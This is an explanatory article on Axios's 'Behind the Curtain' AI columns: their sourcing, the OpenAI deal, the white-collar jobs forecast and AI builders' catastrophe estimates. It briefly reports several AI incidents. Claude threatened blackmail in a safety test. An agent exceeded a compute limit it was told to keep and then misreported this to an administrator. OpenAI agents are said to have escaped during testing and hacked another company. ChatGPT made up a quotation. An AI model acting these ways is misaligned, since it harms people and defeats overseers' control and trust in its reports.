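# Mike Allen's "Behind the Curtain" columns on AI at Axios

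## Who writes the column, for whom and from what sources

"Behind the Curtain" is a column that Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen write together for Axios, an American news company that covers politics, business and technology. The two men founded Axios with Roy Schwartz in 2016 and launched it the next year. VandeHei is its chief executive. Allen writes its daily morning newsletter, Axios AM, where the column often runs as the first item. Since 2024 many of the columns have been about artificial intelligence. In these, VandeHei and Allen mainly argue that officials and executives should take seriously what the people building AI say about lost jobs and the risk of catastrophe.

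Allen and his co-author, Jim VandeHei, made their names as political reporters, and the column matters in Washington because of who reads it. *The Future?* (2010), in the Columbia Journalism Review, quotes VandeHei as writing of Allen's earlier newsletter that the tens of thousands of people who matter most "all read it and most feed it". Much the same is now true of the column's AI coverage. The officials who might regulate AI companies read Allen, so the heads of those companies have good reason to talk to him.

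A few terms come up throughout. A large language model is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language; OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are familiar examples. An AI lab is a company that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or outdo a human being, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field.

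VandeHei and Allen explain the technology plainly and sometimes loosely. In an August 6, 2025, column that ran at the top of Axios AM, they wrote that language models came from ingesting "the totality of human information online" (Axios, 2025). A few lines later they narrowed this to mostly public web data.

### From Playbook to Axios AM

Allen reported for the Washington Post, the New York Times and Time before he joined Politico for its launch in 2007. VandeHei had left the Post to help found it. At Politico, Allen wrote Playbook, a morning email for people in politics and lobbying. BuzzFeed News' *Be Smart*, a profile of Allen from early 2018, describes Playbook as the most influential must-read in Washington in its prime. Allen stopped writing it in July 2016. He and VandeHei had also used the column's title before Axios, for a "Behind the Curtain" series at Politico that Adweek's *'Top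 Journalist' Mike Allen Guesses His Role In Leibovich Book* discusses.

Axios AM kept Playbook's mix of scoops and digests but was shorter, with at most ten stories. In 2018, according to BuzzFeed News, Allen and VandeHei chose the first item between 4:15 and 5 each morning. Allen gathered material in long phone calls with people from both parties. Jason Miller, a former Trump campaign adviser, said Allen referred to this as his "getting smart" time. Cox Enterprises bought Axios in 2022 at a valuation of $525 million. Cox holds 70 percent, and the founders and staff kept the rest.

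### What the labels do to an argument

Axios calls its house style Smart Brevity, also the title of a book Allen co-wrote, according to Penguin Random House's *Mike Allen*. Sentences are short, most of the detail is in bullet points, and paragraphs open with stock labels such as "Why it matters" and "The bottom line".

"Why you should be AI-obsessed", a short column of September 2, 2025, which Axios (2025) also ran in the newsletter, is a fair example. It first grants that every AI company and investor has a huge incentive to hype. It then argues that the hype could be empty only if the chiefs of America's seven biggest companies were all deluded about where they are spending their money. Under "Reality check", it gives one sentence to a serious objection, that many people had begun to think progress was slowing and superintelligence was not close. It replies, under "Yes, but", that its writers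 are "still betting that massive changes are coming", well before governments and many companies are ready.

A reader can tell from the labels which sentence is the objection and which is supposed to beat it before reading either. But the supposed rebuttal here is a bet. The point about the seven chief executives doesn't settle much either, because companies in a race can all overspend without anyone being deluded. Each may think that falling behind would be worse than wasting the money. VandeHei and Allen go on to give six reasons for their obsession, which in a longer article would have to answer the objection directly but in this format only have to come after it.

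"Why it matters" has also drawn criticism. Jon Lovett, a former speechwriter for Barack Obama, complained to VandeHei on a podcast that Axios had explained the importance of America's exit from the Paris climate accord as a win for Trump and a defeat for Democrats, without mentioning the planet. VandeHei replied that people should judge the coverage as a whole, as BuzzFeed News reported. Lovett's complaint mostly doesn't apply to the AI columns, which do discuss consequences. Their weakness is that the reason a story matters can come from the person being interviewed. In April 2026, the "Why it matters" section of a column about an interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave Altman's own claim that superintelligence is so close that America needs a new social contract.

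### Private talks and public stages

Much of the material comes from conversations that readers cannot check. In their November 24 *Behind the Curtain* column, VandeHei and Allen (2026) cite talks with "hundreds of people" who build or regulate AI, and add that President Trump's top cyber officials privately agree with them. They name none of these people. In their September 2025 Axios column, they wrote that they were unusual in both running a business and writing about business, and that many companies' internal budget talks were "heavy on jobs that won't exist in 18 months". Readers cannot tell whether "many" means five companies or fifty, or how many of the executives involved got the idea from Axios.

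The access produces news. Over three days in June 2026, Allen's Axios author page, *Mike Allen*, listed a report that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to limit its next release and a scoop that Anthropic's Fable 5 model was on track to return.

Axios also hosts AI executives at its "AI+" summits in Washington, San Francisco and New York. It publishes AI newsletters, and since September 2025 it has made "The Axios Show", a series of video interviews. In the first episode, Allen interviewed Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Axios, 2025).

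Allen has interviewed leaders of AI companies at least five times since late 2025. On December 4, 2025, at the San Francisco summit, he questioned Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away and guessed that it would still need one or two breakthroughs on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) also quoted him as saying that AI-assisted attacks on energy and water systems were "probably almost already happening now". By May 2026 he was talking of AGI in four years or even less, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

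In March 2026, Allen interviewed Dina Powell McCormick, the president of Meta, at the Washington summit. Axios reported the interview in *Meta president says AI is "the transformation of humanity"* (2026). Eight years earlier, as a departing White House official, she had been a guest at Axios's first-anniversary party.

The other three interviews were with Altman. The first, in April, lasted half an hour, and Axios (2026) published the column on April 6, the day OpenAI released a 13-page plan for taxing and sharing the wealth from AI. Altman told Allen that a world-shaking cyberattack that year was "totally possible". Allen and his colleague Maria Curi interviewed him again on September 2, at a G20 summit on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. By then, OpenAI's agents had escaped during testing and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Altman told Axios (2026) that the next models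 would be "sobering for everybody" and that progress on safety would now determine how quickly OpenAI released models. In the third interview, four days later, he told Allen that there had never been a better time to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* compared the two claims and observed that neither was false and that OpenAI needed the public to believe both.

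Allen and VandeHei together interviewed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, by video in January 2026, according to a staff member at Axios (2026). Amodei had also given them his warning about white-collar jobs in May 2025. Other Axios interviews are easy to mistake for Allen's. VandeHei interviewed Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, and Marc Caputo asked Trump in June 2026, for Axios (2026), whether Anthropic threatened national security. Trump answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." In July, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the AI labs, spoke for an hour with the "Behind the Curtain" video series and called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". Huang also told Axios (2026) that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

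The sources do not all agree, and the authors have interviewed at least one who thinks their main theme is wrong. But nearly everyone on the list has a large financial interest in AI, so even tough interviews with each of them could still produce an insiders' picture.

### Does access make a reporter lenient?

People were asking about Allen's relationship with his sources long before he wrote about AI. Mark Leibovich profiled him for the New York Times Magazine in 2010 and described a network of "friend-sources" in the White House and Congress. Leibovich thought the label "access journalist" was somewhat loaded but applicable, and called the affection between Allen and the political establishment "mutual and somewhat transactional". CJR quoted the profile at length and was harsher, citing a Politico story that reproduced a statement by Dick Cheney attacking President Obama and included no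 follow-up questions.

In November 2013 Erik Wemple, a media critic at the Washington Post, searched the archive of Playbook, Allen's Politico newsletter, for its advertisers and concluded that they got "adoring coverage" in the parts they had not paid for. A weekly advertising slot then cost $35,000, according to The Daily Beast's *Politico's Mike Allen Called Out*, and the advertisers included the US Chamber of Commerce, BP and Goldman Sachs. CJR's *Politico's Mike Allen goes native* (2013) said that Allen's coverage involved an exchange of money as well as access. Poynter (2014) gives a timeline of the dispute.

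Politico rejected all of it. VandeHei, who was running the company, called the story "nonsense", and the editor, John Harris, said it had no merit "in any shape or form". Allen stayed silent for weeks and then called Wemple's posts "false and insulting". He said he had published more than eight million words of Playbook and "you could cherry-pick items to make any case you wanted". His objection has some merit, because a search for advertisers' names will turn up friendly items about advertisers. Showing that the money bought those items would require knowing how Allen treated similar groups that had not paid. Wemple gave a partial answer, saying that good-government groups such as Common Cause hardly appeared in Playbook except as the butt of a joke.

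Salon's *Mike Allen should just admit he does advocacy journalism* (2013) suggested that the newsletter reflected its sponsors' beliefs because Allen shared them, which would require no deal between them. This probably fits the AI columns better than Wemple's explanation does, because VandeHei already thinks highly of AI. He talks to Claude on long hikes and has said that anyone who finds AI overhyped is "on drugs or just not using it correctly", according to CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026).

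VandeHei defended access reporting in general to BuzzFeed News, saying that the journalists who complain about access are those without sources, and that the real question is "What do you do with it?" On AI, the record is mixed. The April 2026 Axios column lists OpenAI's proposals and quotes no outside critic. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune the same day, quoted critics who called the plan a cover for "regulatory nihilism". VandeHei and Allen did raise their own doubts, writing that Altman had every reason to hype the technology and that the plan was as much corporate strategy as policy, but they ended by calling his admission "historic" whatever his motives. Allen also asked Altman directly why anyone should trust him, and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Top Tech CEO Gives Anything But Straight Answer* judged that he got no straight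 reply.

Better evidence against leniency came in November. Allen (2026), in *Axios AM*, led the November 24 newsletter with his colleague Madison Mills's report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release. Several employees said their executives had lost touch with the danger. A newsroom protecting its access to the two labs would be unlikely to have put that story first. The next day Amodei publicly disputed Axios's coverage on a different point, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026).

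Still, a reporter can be too easy on AI executives' warnings as well as their boasts. These executives often bring Allen warnings, and some critics say that fear is itself a form of marketing for AI companies.

### The deal with OpenAI

Axios also takes money from one of the companies it covers. In January 2025 it announced a three-year agreement under which OpenAI would pay to start Axios newsletters in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. ChatGPT would use Axios stories in its answers, with attribution and links, and Axios would get OpenAI's technology (Axios, 2025). Not long before, VandeHei had mocked the "welfare-state mentality" of publishers "begging OpenAI and Google for money", as quoted in Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025).

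By August 2026 the arrangement had grown to cover thirteen local newsletters, and CJR reported that it also lets OpenAI train its models on Axios's free published stories. Neither company would tell the magazine how much OpenAI pays, or whether Axios has given up the right to sue. VandeHei defended the deal as an ordinary sale, saying that if the payment feels like "a fair transaction price, you say yes". He said the contract doesn't mention editorial independence because both sides took it for granted: "There's an assumption that we're gonna write what we write." He thinks readers should judge whether the coverage is biased.

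CJR noted that Axios had kept reporting damaging allegations against OpenAI, including over ChatGPT's alleged role in teenage suicides. But readers need to know about the financial deal to judge whether the coverage is biased, and CJR found that Axios leaves it out of most of its OpenAI coverage unless the story is about media deals. One staff member told the magazine that the lack of disclosure had contributed to unease among reporters.

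The AI pieces are inconsistent in disclosing Axios's ties to OpenAI. The April 2026 column on Altman's plan ends with a proper disclosure, which mentions the licensing and the money for local newsletters but not the training of models. The August 2025 column, about who owns the text that AI learns from, mentions in passing that Axios has a deal with OpenAI. "Why you should be AI-obsessed" and the column of November 24, 2026 have no disclosure, but neither names OpenAI. The lack of disclosure is harder to excuse in the September 2026 interview in Chapel Hill, which begins with Altman asking readers to take OpenAI's word for how capable its next models will be.

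## The warning about white-collar jobs and how it has held up

The best-known of the AI columns, "A white-collar bloodbath", ran on May 28, 2025. In it, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Two days later, Barack Obama shared the column and one other article with his nearly 130 million social media followers, writing that the two pieces described AI's "rapidly accelerating impact", according to *Barack Obama and Steve Bannon agree on something* (2025). The forecast upset the Trump administration, which wanted to encourage innovation to compete with China, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*.

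Since then unemployment has fallen slightly, to 4.0 percent in November 2026, while young people have found it harder to get hired in the jobs most exposed to AI. Whether this counts for or against the column depends partly on which claims were Amodei's and which the column added.

### Amodei's forecast and the authors' additions

Amodei gave the two numbers and the time range, which VandeHei and Allen paraphrase. The only number they quote directly comes from a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". He also expected companies to move from using AI to help people with their work to having AI do the work, perhaps in a couple of years or less. The word "bloodbath" is VandeHei and Allen's and isn't in any of his quoted remarks, but in Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (September 2025), VandeHei wrote that Amodei "foresaw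 a white-collar bloodbath" in the interview.

The column also describes how "Amodei and others fear" this would happen. The labs keep improving their models, the government says little, and most people pay no attention. Then, "almost overnight", business leaders notice how much they could save. They stop creating new jobs, stop refilling the ones people leave, and finally replace their remaining staff with AI agents. The forecast is hard to test early on because the first steps involve no layoffs, so for a while the labor market would look much as it does in an ordinary hiring slowdown.

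VandeHei and Allen cite talks with "scores of CEOs", all of whom were trying to work out when AI could replace workers at scale. They conclude that this could eliminate tens of millions of jobs very quickly. They list layoffs of 6,000 people at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, but only CrowdStrike's quoted explanation mentions AI. They also disclose that Axios managers must explain why AI won't be doing a job before hiring for it. This rule is better evidence than the talks with anonymous CEOs because a real employer applied it. It also means that a company can stop hiring because its boss believes in AI, whether or not AI can do the work yet.

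In May 2025, 170.5 million Americans were working or looking for work, and 7.2 million of them, or 4.2 percent, were unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025). With a labor force of that size, 10 percent unemployment would mean 17.1 million people out of work, 9.8 million more than in May 2025. At 20 percent it would be 34.1 million, or 26.9 million more. The three layoffs in the column total 8,000 jobs, less than a thousandth of the increase needed to reach even 10 percent.

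### The objections

Allison Morrow of CNN pointed out that Amodei had cited no research or evidence for the 50 percent figure, and VandeHei and Allen don't explain how he arrived at it. The only Anthropic research they describe found that people were still using AI mainly to help with their jobs.

Morrow also asked Aaron Sojourner, a labor economist, about the scenario of 10 percent growth with 20 percent of people out of work. He said it would take a 30 percent jump in labor productivity, and that the spread of computers in the 1980s and 1990s brought growth of only 2 to 3 percent. His arithmetic is sound. If unemployment rose from 4.2 to 20 percent, about a sixth fewer people would be working, and each would have to produce about 32 percent more for total output to grow 10 percent. This assumes the change happens in one year. If unemployment rose that much over five years of 10 percent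 growth, productivity would have to grow about 14 percent a year, which is still several times faster than in the computer era.

In June 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, accused Amodei of describing AI as so scary, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. He also argued, "Whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people." Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed only Anthropic could build safe AI and that he wanted a transparency standard for every developer, Anthropic included. On jobs, it said only that he stood by his concerns, according to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says*. This did not answer Huang's argument about hiring, which was the better of the two.

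Huang went further in the spring of 2026, calling the claim about half of entry-level jobs "ridiculous" and saying that some CEOs develop a "God complex" (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). He argued that people who predict mass job losses confuse a job's tasks with its purpose. In his view, software engineers write code in order to solve problems, and demand for code far exceeds supply. He added that warnings could do harm by steering graduates away from software engineering when America needs more engineers. This criticism applies directly to the column, which advised people in vulnerable jobs to reconsider their career paths. But Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, so he has his own reasons for not wanting the public to worry about it.

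Other critics objected to the warning itself. In *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, Olson (2026) called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and argued that job losses had replaced human extinction as the industry's favorite threat. In *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Always Nigh*, Romero (2025) took Amodei at his word and replied, "Then stop." Romero argued that someone who foresees this much damage has a duty to avoid it or at least compensate people for it.

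### The token tax

As compensation, Amodei suggested to VandeHei and Allen that perhaps 3 percent of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models could go to the government, which would redistribute it. He called this a "token tax", after the small chunks of text that language models process. VandeHei and Allen added that if AI advances as he expects, the tax "could raise trillions of dollars".

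To raise $1 trillion at 3 percent of revenue, AI companies would need about $33 trillion in revenue, roughly what the American economy produces in a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue in April 2026 was $30 billion, and 3 percent of that is $900 million. The column gives no time period, so a fairer test might spread the $1 trillion over ten years, or $100 billion a year. That would still take about 110 companies of Anthropic's size. If the money went only to the extra 26.9 million people out of work at 20 percent unemployment, each would get about $3,700 a year.

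So the sentence about trillions is true only if AI has already become a large part of the economy. Amodei may well have such an economy in mind, but the column didn't tell readers how far away it was. By June 2026 he was suggesting that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*.

### The October column

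VandeHei and Allen returned to the subject on October 29, 2025, with "How an AI job apocalypse unfolds". Amazon had just announced 14,000 white-collar job cuts, and JPMorgan and Walmart were among the companies planning to slow hiring. VandeHei and Allen wrote that all of them cited AI. Their other example was Mercor, a two-year-old company that pays doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train AI to do work like theirs. Investors had just valued it at $10 billion. They also told readers not to take comfort from record share prices, because investors were betting on bigger profits with fewer workers.

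They wrote that all this matched what CEOs kept telling them privately. A month earlier, VandeHei had reported that he and Allen spoke to 20 CEOs in one week and that all of them were reducing hiring plans. These talks are reasonable evidence of what executives intended but weaker evidence of why, because a company cutting staff may prefer to credit AI rather than admit to weak sales or earlier overhiring. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*, Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, said that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any job cuts. She also noted that layoffs can help pay for AI, which means that AI can lead to job cuts even when it does none of the work of the people laid off.

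The year after the column didn't look like an apocalypse. Unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent a year later. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, had 269,000 more jobs in October 2026 than at their low in October 2025, the month of the column, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Summary* (2026). Finance, however, has lost 129,000 jobs since a peak in May 2025, though the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026) doesn't attribute this to AI.

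The low unemployment rate is partly misleading, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Rainey (2026) noted in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force shrank by about a million people over the year. But that is too few to hide unemployment on the scale Amodei described. If the same share of adults were in the labor force as in May 2025, and all the additional people were unemployed, the rate would be about 4.9 percent.

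### Anthropic's own economist

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, drew on 18 months of the company's research to argue in an essay on X that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and the share of people of prime working age with a job was close to its highest in decades, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

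In his main test, McCrory used government data to compare people whose jobs contain many tasks that customers use Claude to automate with less exposed workers. Unemployment had not risen in the first group relative to the second. This is a better test than the national rate because a strong economy could hide losses in a few occupations but would be less likely to hide a gap between the two groups. McCrory explained the result by saying that AI's abilities are still "stubbornly jagged". He found no occupation in the Labor Department's catalog in which Claude handles every task, and people with more expertise get better results from it. He also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably in the following year.

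McCrory was contradicting his own chief executive, so this is hard to dismiss as the company line. But his test can overlook people seeking their first job, which is where the column's story begins. The government's survey sorts unemployed people by their last job, so it can't place a graduate who has never had one, and a graduate who gives up looking and goes back to school isn't counted as unemployed. If companies stopped hiring beginners and kept everyone else, McCrory's comparison could miss most of the effect. He did acknowledge that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had softened.

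### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence on hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study by three Stanford economists that was first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect, and follows employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

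They found no widespread job losses across the workforce as a whole. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people who held exposed jobs at the start, there are now 89, and there would be 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest. The shortfall is 19 percent, up from 15 percent in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

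Two other findings fit the column's account. The gap comes from companies hiring fewer young people, and young workers in exposed jobs have not been leaving or losing them at a higher rate. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly for assistance.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed jobs were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Education is the most serious complication. Young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many people in each occupation have degrees cut this difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates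 and remote work as well cut it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

That adjustment is hard to interpret. The market for graduates may be weak for reasons unrelated to AI. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026 and thought AI might be part of the reason. Alternatively, AI may be good at the textbook knowledge that a degree provides, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which supports AI as a cause. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

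### How the forecasters changed their accounts

By September 2025, Amodei had hedged his forecast, telling VandeHei on stage that with an exponential "you can't be sure" (Axios, *Washington's next big debate*, 2025). By May 2026, he had also taken up an argument much like Huang's. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described this as a change of narrative. Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. If AI automates 90 percent of a job, Amodei said, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive.

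Whether this saves jobs depends on demand. If each worker produces ten times as much, a profession keeps all its workers only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy only three times as much, 70 percent of the jobs disappear. Lawyers might find many new clients at a tenth of the price, but it is harder to imagine companies wanting ten times as many payroll reports. Amodei also warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so workers could lose their jobs well before demand caught up.

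The following month he sounded gloomier again. In an economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) concedes that some job displacement may be intrinsic to the technology. The company sets out responses for unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent and higher, and admits that it can't confidently forecast what AI will be able to do even a few years ahead. This position is much more cautious than the one in the column.

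OpenAI has moved further toward optimism. Sam Altman said in 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". In the same week Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, told a Vatican conference that AI might well displace human labor on a very large scale. Axios reported the disagreement and judged that the truth probably lay somewhere in between, a less alarming conclusion than either of the job columns had reached. It also reported that openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed had risen by more than 18 percent in a year, while openings overall had fallen. The rise counts against the pessimists' view, since coding is one of the things AI does best, but it doesn't mean that beginners are getting the jobs.

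### What can be judged before 2030

The period Amodei gave runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The earliest version of his forecast, in which unemployment reached 10 percent within a year, was wrong. "Behind the Curtain" also described a "common consensus" that the switch to AI agents would come gradually and then suddenly, "perhaps next year". If that meant sudden job losses, it was wrong too, as there is no sign of them in the national figures as of November 2026.

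The first step in the column's account, in which companies stop hiring beginners, has at least partly happened, though how much AI is responsible is uncertain. Amodei's expectation that people would hand over more of their work also has some support. Anthropic reported in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) that users were increasingly delegating whole tasks to Claude. The last step, in which companies replace their existing staff on a large scale, hasn't happened.

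The claim about half of entry-level white-collar jobs will be the hardest to settle, because neither Amodei nor "Behind the Curtain" defined such a job or gave a starting number. The Stanford gap is the closest substitute. It grew by four percentage points in eleven months, and at that pace it would reach around 36 percent by May 2030, which would be terrible for young workers but still short of half. Amodei would presumably object that a straight line is the wrong projection for a technology improving exponentially, and he may be right. But he only said that AI "could" do this, so even low unemployment in 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong.

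## The argument that AI's builders should be believed

Official statistics will eventually show how good the jobs forecast was. Nothing similar can check a forecast of catastrophe in advance, so on that subject VandeHei and Allen argue mainly from the people who make it. Over several columns they have built an argument with five steps:

1. The people who build large language models can't explain why the models do what they do.
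2. They are building stronger ones anyway.
3. Many of them put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more.
4. Some have quit over it.
5. So outsiders should act as if the builders may be right.

"AI's doom or boom" (February 27, 2024) consisted almost entirely of the third step. VandeHei and Allen set aside whether AI would destroy humanity and listed what AI's creators had said on the question. Amodei, Altman, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, had all signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The list also included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who fits badly because the "catastrophic risks" she described included misinformation, disruption to jobs, bias and loss of privacy.

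"The scariest AI reality", published on June 9, 2025, covered only the first step of the argument. A week later, VandeHei and Allen made the whole argument in "What if they're right?". They took the title from Amodei, who had complained to them that everyone assumes AI's optimists and doomers are exaggerating and nobody asks whether they're right.

The question is clever because a reader can take it seriously without believing the builders. Suppose a reader thinks there is only one chance in ten that the builders know what they are talking about, and that otherwise there is no danger. If the builders put the risk at 10 percent, the reader should still put it at 1 percent, which is very high for the death of everyone alive. But the same reasoning would work for anyone who predicted something frightening enough. A lot depends on whether the builders deserve one chance in ten or one in a million,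 which the first four steps of the argument have to establish.

### What the builders don't understand

Engineers write the training program and choose the data. The program then adjusts billions of numbers inside a network, a little at a time, to make it better at predicting text. Nobody decides what any one number is for. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, told Axios that "you're sort of growing it". To answer a question, the network runs the text through these numbers, produces a score for each possible next word, and repeats the process for the word after that. An engineer can read every number and redo the arithmetic, but can't usefully explain why the network gave one answer rather than another.

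For example, the June 9 column describes a safety test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude access to fictional emails, and Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer over an affair. VandeHei and Allen wrote that Anthropic could not fully explain why.

VandeHei and Allen were building on *AI's scariest mystery* (2023), an Axios article by their colleague Scott Rosenberg, who treated randomness as part of the puzzle because chatbots can give different answers to the same question. Randomness is a separate matter, since developers can turn it down with a setting called temperature, and a model that always gave the same answer would be no easier to explain. Rosenberg also quoted Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, who thought the mystery "vastly exaggerated" and said researchers had fantastic tools for taking networks apart but lacked money and prestige. VandeHei and Allen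 left out this objection and called the builders' ignorance "indisputable".

Since then the labs have supplied the money. By September 2026 every leading lab had a team working on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain its behavior. One of the main tools is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity down into "features", only a few of which are active at a time. In June 2024 OpenAI used this method to find 16 million features in GPT-4. Many seemed to match concepts people would recognize, but more work was needed to understand how the model used them, according to Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks*. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released what was then the largest open set of such tools, which it compared to a microscope. Its researchers hope to detect when a model's stated reasoning doesn't match what is happening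 inside it.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, preferred to compare the work to "doing an MRI on the models", as Windows Central reported. The comparison is more modest than it sounds, because a brain scan doesn't show what a patient is planning. Narayanan was probably too optimistic, because researchers in 2026 can't fully explain why a model answered as it did or certify that it has no hidden aim, though they can find many of the concepts active in it as it answers.

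Much of the monitoring relies on a simpler method, reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, but this is also getting harder. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models did. OpenAI said this wasn't intentional, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*.

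None of this proves that the models are dangerous. The AI companies argue that people don't have to understand a technology fully to trust it, and they have a point. Bayer sold aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Trials were enough because aspirin does the same thing in a trial as it does at home, but a language model can mislead the people testing it. In its safety report on the models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) described a test in which an agent had 100 credits of computing power and an instruction not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500 for a second agent it was directing, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original amount.

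### A quotation that OpenAI confirmed

VandeHei and Allen used ChatGPT for part of the technical explanation in the June 9 column, and told readers that a human at OpenAI had confirmed the text was accurate. In that text, ChatGPT quoted OpenAI's researchers as admitting that they had no "human-understandable explanations for why the model generates particular outputs". Web searches turn up no OpenAI publication with that quotation. The nearest match is from May 2023, when OpenAI's researchers wrote of language models that "our understanding of how they work internally is still very limited", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported.

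According to ChatGPT, OpenAI had also changed GPT-4's architecture, found that some versions hallucinated (made things up) more than earlier ones, and admitted that "more research is needed" to understand why. That quotation probably comes from the same safety report on o3 and o4-mini, where it doesn't refer to GPT-4. On a test of questions about people, o3 hallucinated 33 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for an earlier model, o1. OpenAI's partial explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct claims and more false ones.

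So ChatGPT seems to have made something up, and whoever checked it at OpenAI missed it. ChatGPT has no special access to its own workings, and it writes about itself the same way it writes about anything else. The column's point still holds, because VandeHei and Allen also quote Altman saying "We certainly have not solved interpretability" and Amodei writing that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and either quotation would have been enough to support it.

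### One chance in ten of what?

The third step depends on p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people count only extinction as such a catastrophe, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. In June 2025, VandeHei and Allen used p(doom) to mean the probability that AI destroys humanity. They wrote that AI's makers put the chance that it "wipes away our species" at one in ten, maybe one in five, and gave Amodei's figure as 10 to 25 percent.

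Amodei gave that figure in 2023 on a podcast, the Logan Bartlett Show. He was estimating the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (October 17, 2023). A world war or a lasting global dictatorship might qualify, and either would leave survivors. VandeHei and Allen turned this into the chance of human extinction in February 2024 and again in June 2025. The Daily Mail had already reported it as the chance of AI "destroying humanity", according to The Blaze's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company*.

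Three months later VandeHei asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, and then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). This answer is vaguer than the one he gave on the podcast and leaves out any outcome in between. The 25 percent is also the top of his earlier range, so he may have become more worried or may have been counting milder disasters.

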